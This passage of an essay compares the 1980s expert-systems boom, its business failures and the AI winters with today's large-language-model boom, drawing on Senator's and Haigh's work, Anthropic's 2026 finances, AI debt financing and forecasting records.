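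Nearly all the founders rejected this. Friedland said there was a market, but none of their management teams had worked out how to enter it. IntelliCorp went through five chief executives, and the head of Friedland's next company spent $1 million on signs so that drivers on the freeway could see its building. Denny Brown of Teknowledge said the systems paid for themselves. His team built one to detect fraud and mismanagement at General Motors dealerships, which only two people at the dealerships' lender knew how to do. Shortly before the trial version was ready, a dealer's bankruptcy cost the lender $8 million. When the team ran the program on the dealer's old books, they found it would have caught the problem about a year early.

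Brown's story is good evidence that an expert system could be worth a lot to one customer. It reveals little about how many such customers there were, which is what Harmon was disputing. Friedland's explanation is weaker. Haigh pointed out at the meeting that most technology companies fail and most academics aren't great chief executives, but that somebody was going to get rich from databases even if Larry Ellison of Oracle didn't. Founders also have an obvious reason to believe that the customers existed.

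Harmon's argument has a gap too. Companies may have stopped asking for "expert systems" because they were getting the same thing under another name.

### The technology moved into other software

Reid Smith of Schlumberger thought companies had kept using expert systems. He and his colleagues had gone through thirty years of papers from the AI association's conference on innovative applications. Expert systems dominated the 1989 papers, then gave way to machine learning, vision and robotics. Feigenbaum once told Smith that expert systems hadn't gone away but had stopped being innovative and "disappeared into the fabric". But the papers would show much the same shift if companies had simply given up on expert systems, because the conference covers innovative applications.

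Tracing particular products is more convincing. Neuron Data's technology passed to a German company and then to Fair Isaac, the credit-scoring firm. Neuron Data's founder, Alain Rappaport, believes people there still use the technology, or at least its principles. Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their own products. Feigenbaum recalled that some Oracle employees at a mid-1980s tutorial asked, by the afternoon coffee break, whether that was all there was to it, because they could put it inside their own system. Schlumberger charged its customers 50 cents per foot of borehole for the program that interpreted the tilt of the rock, and Smith said symbolic AI is still part of the company's software.

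Senator gives a good reason why rules ended up inside other products. An expert system usually handled only a small part of a professional's job. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's day, so automating it saves little time. An airline booking may pass through several agents over several days, and the database holds the process together, so any rules have to work with it. Senator isn't a neutral observer here, since Rappaport credits him with building a money-laundering detector on Neuron Data's shell.

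Brian McCune, whose company, Advanced Decision Systems, worked mainly for the government, made the most striking claim. He built a signal analysis system for $1 million. Five years later, he said, an official three levels above his client told him the system had saved $500 million. McCune couldn't say what the system did, so nobody can check the figure. Even a tenth of that saving would have been 50 times what the client paid. McCune's company got the $1 million and contracts for two more systems. The whole company sold in 1991 for about $10 million.

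So expert systems could survive, and even save their users a lot of money, without earning much for the people who built them. Absorption explains where the technology went, but not why the original sellers couldn't turn its usefulness into a large industry.

### Why databases did better

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. The comparison is useful because the two businesses had much in common. Both began with bold ideas that many people doubted. Researchers built impressive prototypes of both, and start-ups with close ties to universities brought them to market at about the same time. Work on both earned Turing Awards, computing's highest honor. But Oracle, which sold relational databases, became one of the world's most successful companies, and no expert systems company came close.

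Brown thought the difference was partly that databases had a standard language, SQL, while every expert system shell was different. McCune and Schorr replied that standards come after success, which seems right. Lisp did get a standard, at the government's insistence, but Fritz Kunze, who sold Lisp software, said the standard had very little effect on the market. McCune's better explanation was that database products replaced systems that companies everywhere were already running, and expert system tools were a long way from doing that.

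However, a relational database is also an empty tool. Oracle's customers already had their payroll records and employed people who could enter them, whereas a specialist's rules of thumb weren't written down, and someone had to spend months getting them from the specialist. This suggests that selling empty expert systems tools was a mistake mainly because they took so much work to fill. That work would also have kept demand low, so even if Harmon is right about the number of buyers, that number could be a result of the knowledge problem.

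The later history of the old shell vendors fits this explanation. Harmon said that several of them found a new market in "business rules", software that applies a company's official procedures automatically. Their customers were mostly banks and government agencies, and Wells Fargo had about 300 people working on rules. The products still used inference engines, but the rules came from manuals and rulebooks, which Harmon called "a very easy kind of knowledge to capture". The tools sold when the knowledge was easy to capture, though never on the scale of databases.

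Syntelligence still doesn't fit this explanation, because it had the knowledge, a finished product and satisfied customers. Hart may be right that it just ran out of money in a bad year, but when Schorr asked him why nobody had started a similar company after the recession, Hart said he didn't know.

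## Whether the 1980s boom is a guide to the present one

Even if expert systems prefigured today's enthusiasm, as Brock claims, today's boom need not end the same way. Ted Senator, an independent consultant, thinks it might, and his paper for AAAI's 2026 conference is the fullest recent case for taking the parallel seriously. He asks what happened to an earlier AI technique once people understood its limits, and sets aside the debate over whether large language models (programs that learn from enormous amounts of text) can reason.

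The opposing view is that the differences matter more. A language model learns its knowledge from data, so nobody has to write it down as rules. One model can serve many fields, and customers already spend far more on language models than they ever did on expert systems.

### Senator's lessons and endings

Senator draws three lessons from the 1980s. AI researchers should make measured claims, because he thinks their excitement crowded out careful analysis and helped cause the AI winter. They should expect a new technique to end up as one component of a larger application, as rules did inside Oracle's database. And they should start from a customer's problem rather than choose a technology first and then look for a problem it could solve.

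He criticizes his own field. He writes that some articles of the mid-1980s implied that qualified AI scientists were scarce enough to choose their sponsors, and he suspects that this attitude drove away sponsors the field later needed.

The second lesson seems right about technology but doesn't show who makes money. Rule engines became components of other products, and their inventors earned little from it. Companies build language models into other software too, but they usually pay the model's developer by usage, which can make supplying a component a very good business.

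Senator also describes three ways a boom can end:

- Disillusionment, in which the technology fails to meet inflated expectations, funding dries up and researchers stop using the term "AI" in their proposals. He thinks this happened to expert systems.
- Realism, in which the boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can and can't do.
- Explosion, in which the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did.

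Brock hopes for realism and thinks it is the most likely ending, though he doesn't rule out an explosion. He gives no probabilities and no way to tell early on which ending is under way.

To measure how far language models have taken over AI research, Senator counted paper titles at AAAI's main conference and its sister conference on innovative applications.

| Conference | Titles with "expert" or "expert system" | Titles with "large language model" or "LLM" |
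|---|---|---|
| Main conference | 8 in 1980, 9 in 1982 | 1 in 2022, 2 in 2023, 72 in 2024, 264 in 2025 |
| Deployed applications | 6 of 30 in 1989, 8 of 21 in 1991, 4 of 18 in 1996 | 4 of 9 in 2025 |

The jump from 2 to 264 in two years exaggerates the contrast with the 1980s, because the main conference is much larger now. The applications conference allows a fairer comparison. Expert systems reached 38 percent of its titles in 1991, and language models reached 44 percent in 2025. On these small samples, the two booms look about equally dominant. The share of titles also seems a poor way to spot a bust in advance, because the 1991 peak came in the same year that Syntelligence closed and two years after Teknowledge merged with another company.

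The two booms differ more in the money involved. The $1 billion that Senator reports for expert systems in 1985 is roughly $2.9 billion in 2024 dollars. He compares it with a Stanford estimate of $252 billion in corporate AI investment in 2024, which is about 87 times as much. That ratio is very rough, because the first figure is an unsourced estimate for one technique, while the second covers AI of every kind and includes acquisitions. Still, the present boom would be far larger even if the true ratio were a third of that. A bust would therefore hurt many more people, though the boom's size doesn't make it safer or more dangerous for the technology.

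### One AI winter or two?

Senator counts two AI winters, one from the mid-1970s to 1980 and another from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. If busts regularly follow booms, there is reason to expect another winter. But in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh denies that the earlier one happened.

Haigh points out that a British research council commissioned the mathematician James Lighthill's damning 1973 report on AI to justify withdrawing money from one controversial lab, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. The report is usually said to have made funders lose faith in AI, first in Britain and then in America. But in the same year, Congress passed a law that barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military use. Vietnam-era worries about military power over universities led to the law, which affected much more than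 AI.

Haigh then checks whether the field shrank and finds that it grew. The AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, or one in every eleven members of the society. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books through the 1970s.

Membership measures interest rather than funding, and Haigh acknowledges that the famous labs may have had a hard time. Their researchers and graduates wrote most of the memoirs, which could explain why people in the field remember a winter. Senator could therefore defend his first winter as a funding squeeze at a few elite labs. But the 1970s don't count as an AI winter if the term requires both funding and interest to fall sharply.

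The later bust is much harder to dispute. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. By 2010, books mentioned AI less than a third as often as they had at the peak, according to his earlier column in the same magazine. But AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and Haigh found no sign that universities anywhere dropped their AI courses.

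The 1980s boom is one clear case, which isn't enough to establish a cycle. It shows that an AI boom can collapse and suggests how, but it isn't evidence of how often booms collapse. The comparison with the present therefore has to rest on the causes of the collapse, and the most important one to check is the difficulty of getting knowledge into the machine.

### Has the knowledge bottleneck gone?

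Senator accepts that much has changed here. He describes a language model as another way to capture knowledge, in this case from text on the internet. He says this knowledge is extensive but uncurated, may be wrong, and is stored in so many numerical weights that people can hardly examine it. By contrast, the builders of expert systems could read every rule, but the systems became unreliable at the edges of their field, lacked common sense and couldn't learn.

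A language model is also much broader than an expert system. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, an early 2025 column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh explains that developers train a model once on a huge body of text and can then use it for many purposes. In a table comparing the two eras, he describes twentieth-century AI as rarely used outside the laboratory and today's AI as widely used on big technology companies' platforms.

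PUFF's rules, by contrast, covered only lungs. AI developers still pay specialists to write and grade training examples, but nobody has to write a separate set of rules for each field. The need to start again with a new expert for every new field has largely gone.

Some of the 1980s difficulty in capturing expert knowledge may remain. Expert systems depended on good practice that specialists follow but cannot recite, and part of that knowledge may be missing from the internet for the same reason it was missing from medical textbooks. A model trained on text could then reproduce the facts of a field and still lack an expert's judgment.

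Programs can learn from more than text, though. Haigh describes how a DeepMind system worked out winning strategies for a range of Atari video games, which suited machine learning because they keep score automatically. Where results are that easy to score, a program may find good practice that no expert has written down. Any gap is likely to last longest in work that is slow or expensive to judge.

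### Paying customers and borrowed money

Many early buyers of expert system tools were only experimenting, and the sellers mistook them for a market. Senator thinks the same thing may be happening again. He cites a finding that 78 percent of organizations used AI for at least one function, but also an MIT project's estimate that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

Anthropic's sales since then are hard to attribute to experiments. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue was $17 billion for the three months to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The best annual revenues of Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group add up to roughly $100 million. Anthropic takes in that much, adjusted for inflation, in less than two days.

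The same filing gives investors some reasons to worry. Revenue grew 47 percent over the previous quarter, compared with 144 percent the quarter before, and an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blames computing capacity bought under short-term deals, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. The loss is weak evidence against the business, because it includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

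Lower prices for new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Teknowledge faced much more severe price competition, as a rival to its expert-system shell soon sold for about half a percent of the price.

Anthropic's spending commitments are a more serious risk. By Nolan's figures, they come to about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The founders of the 1980s could not have taken on commitments that large. If sales keep multiplying, Anthropic will have secured cheap capacity early, but if they level off, it will still owe the money.

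Other companies are borrowing to build. The Bank of England estimates that bond issues for AI by the largest cloud companies will more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), that is around 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Together with chipmakers and data center operators, these cloud companies are borrowing more than the British government. The Bank expects their borrowing needs to grow again in 2027.

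The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one place is now more likely to spread to another. It also says that AI investment has supported global growth and that spillovers from recent market swings have been limited.

The present boom most resembles that of the 1980s in its circular spending. If a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on chips, the sale is real but may stop when the investment does. Inference's early orders from federal agencies were similar. It is unclear how much of today's AI revenue depends on investors in this way, but a good share of it could vanish and the market would still be far larger than the one for expert systems ever was.

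### Forecasts that were too low

Senator's advice to make measured claims assumes that people expect too much of AI, as they did for much of the field's history. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, declared in 1960 that machines would be able to take over any human function in an organization within "much less than 25 years".

By contrast, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most had been too low. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, since things they said would happen in six months generally took six to 18.

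Todd's own forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if the trend continued were also too low, although critics had accused him of believing company hype. In March 2025 he had argued that initial training, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), more computing time for each answer, and software that turns models into agents would all keep driving progress through 2028. So far they have. The Bank of England also reports that leading AI systems, notably agents, kept becoming more capable between July and November 2026.

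Skeptics who judged the technology by its faults did no better. In his early 2025 column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes giving ChatGPT six altered versions of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about choosing a door on a game show. It gave bad advice on all six, and he concluded that the technology excelled at "faking intelligence". That model's faults were a poor guide to later models, whereas expert systems remained brittle.

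This counts against disillusionment as a description of the boom so far, since people are unlikely to be disappointed by a technology that keeps improving faster than they forecast. It is less reassuring about the future, because eighteen months is a short time and forecasts made while a boom is still growing tend to look cautious. Todd was also scoring predictions about the progress of AI, whereas share prices depend on profits many years away. Shareholders could overestimate those profits even if AI progresses faster than forecast.

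### A crash without a failure, and a failure without a crash

Investors can lose heavily on a technology that works. Haigh's examples in Communications of the ACM include American railroads, which transformed the country after 1850 while overexcited European investors paid for far too many of them. J.P. Morgan then built his fortune by buying the struggling lines cheaply. Cisco, which made networking equipment, briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. By early 2025 it was no longer in the top 50, though its sales and profits were higher than in 2000. Haigh expects today's investors to be disappointed even if AI lives up to its promise.

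Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has made a milder version of the same point, warning that success for AI would not guarantee success for every highly valued company (Insurance Journal, 2025).

The BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reports the Bank's comment that today's AI companies, unlike those of the dotcom boom, have "positive cash flows". The Bank said this in December 2025, before the borrowing of 2026.

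A technology can also disappoint without a crash. In 1966 an American government panel judged machine translation a failure, and federal funding for it all but ended. Hardly any private investors had money at stake, so the damage was limited to the research groups.

Senator's three endings do not separate these two kinds of trouble. His example of an explosion is the internet, and he mentions its "growing pains" after the hype of the late 1990s. Those pains included one of the largest stock market crashes in history. The internet had both an explosion and a financial bust within a few years, and AI could also have both.

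A financial bust could still set the technology back. Haigh notes that governments paid for most AI in the twentieth century and investors pay for most of it now, so a fall in share prices could cut research budgets even if the models were improving. Revenue from customers would give developers some protection that the labs of the 1980s lacked, but probably not enough for them to keep building at the present rate.

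Research also continues during an AI winter. Neural networks, the basis of today's models, improved during the last one, largely outside the leading AI labs. Bell Labs trained them to read handwritten digits, and in 1996 NCR put that technology into its commercial check-reading machines, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM. Attendance at AI conferences didn't reach its lowest point until three years later.
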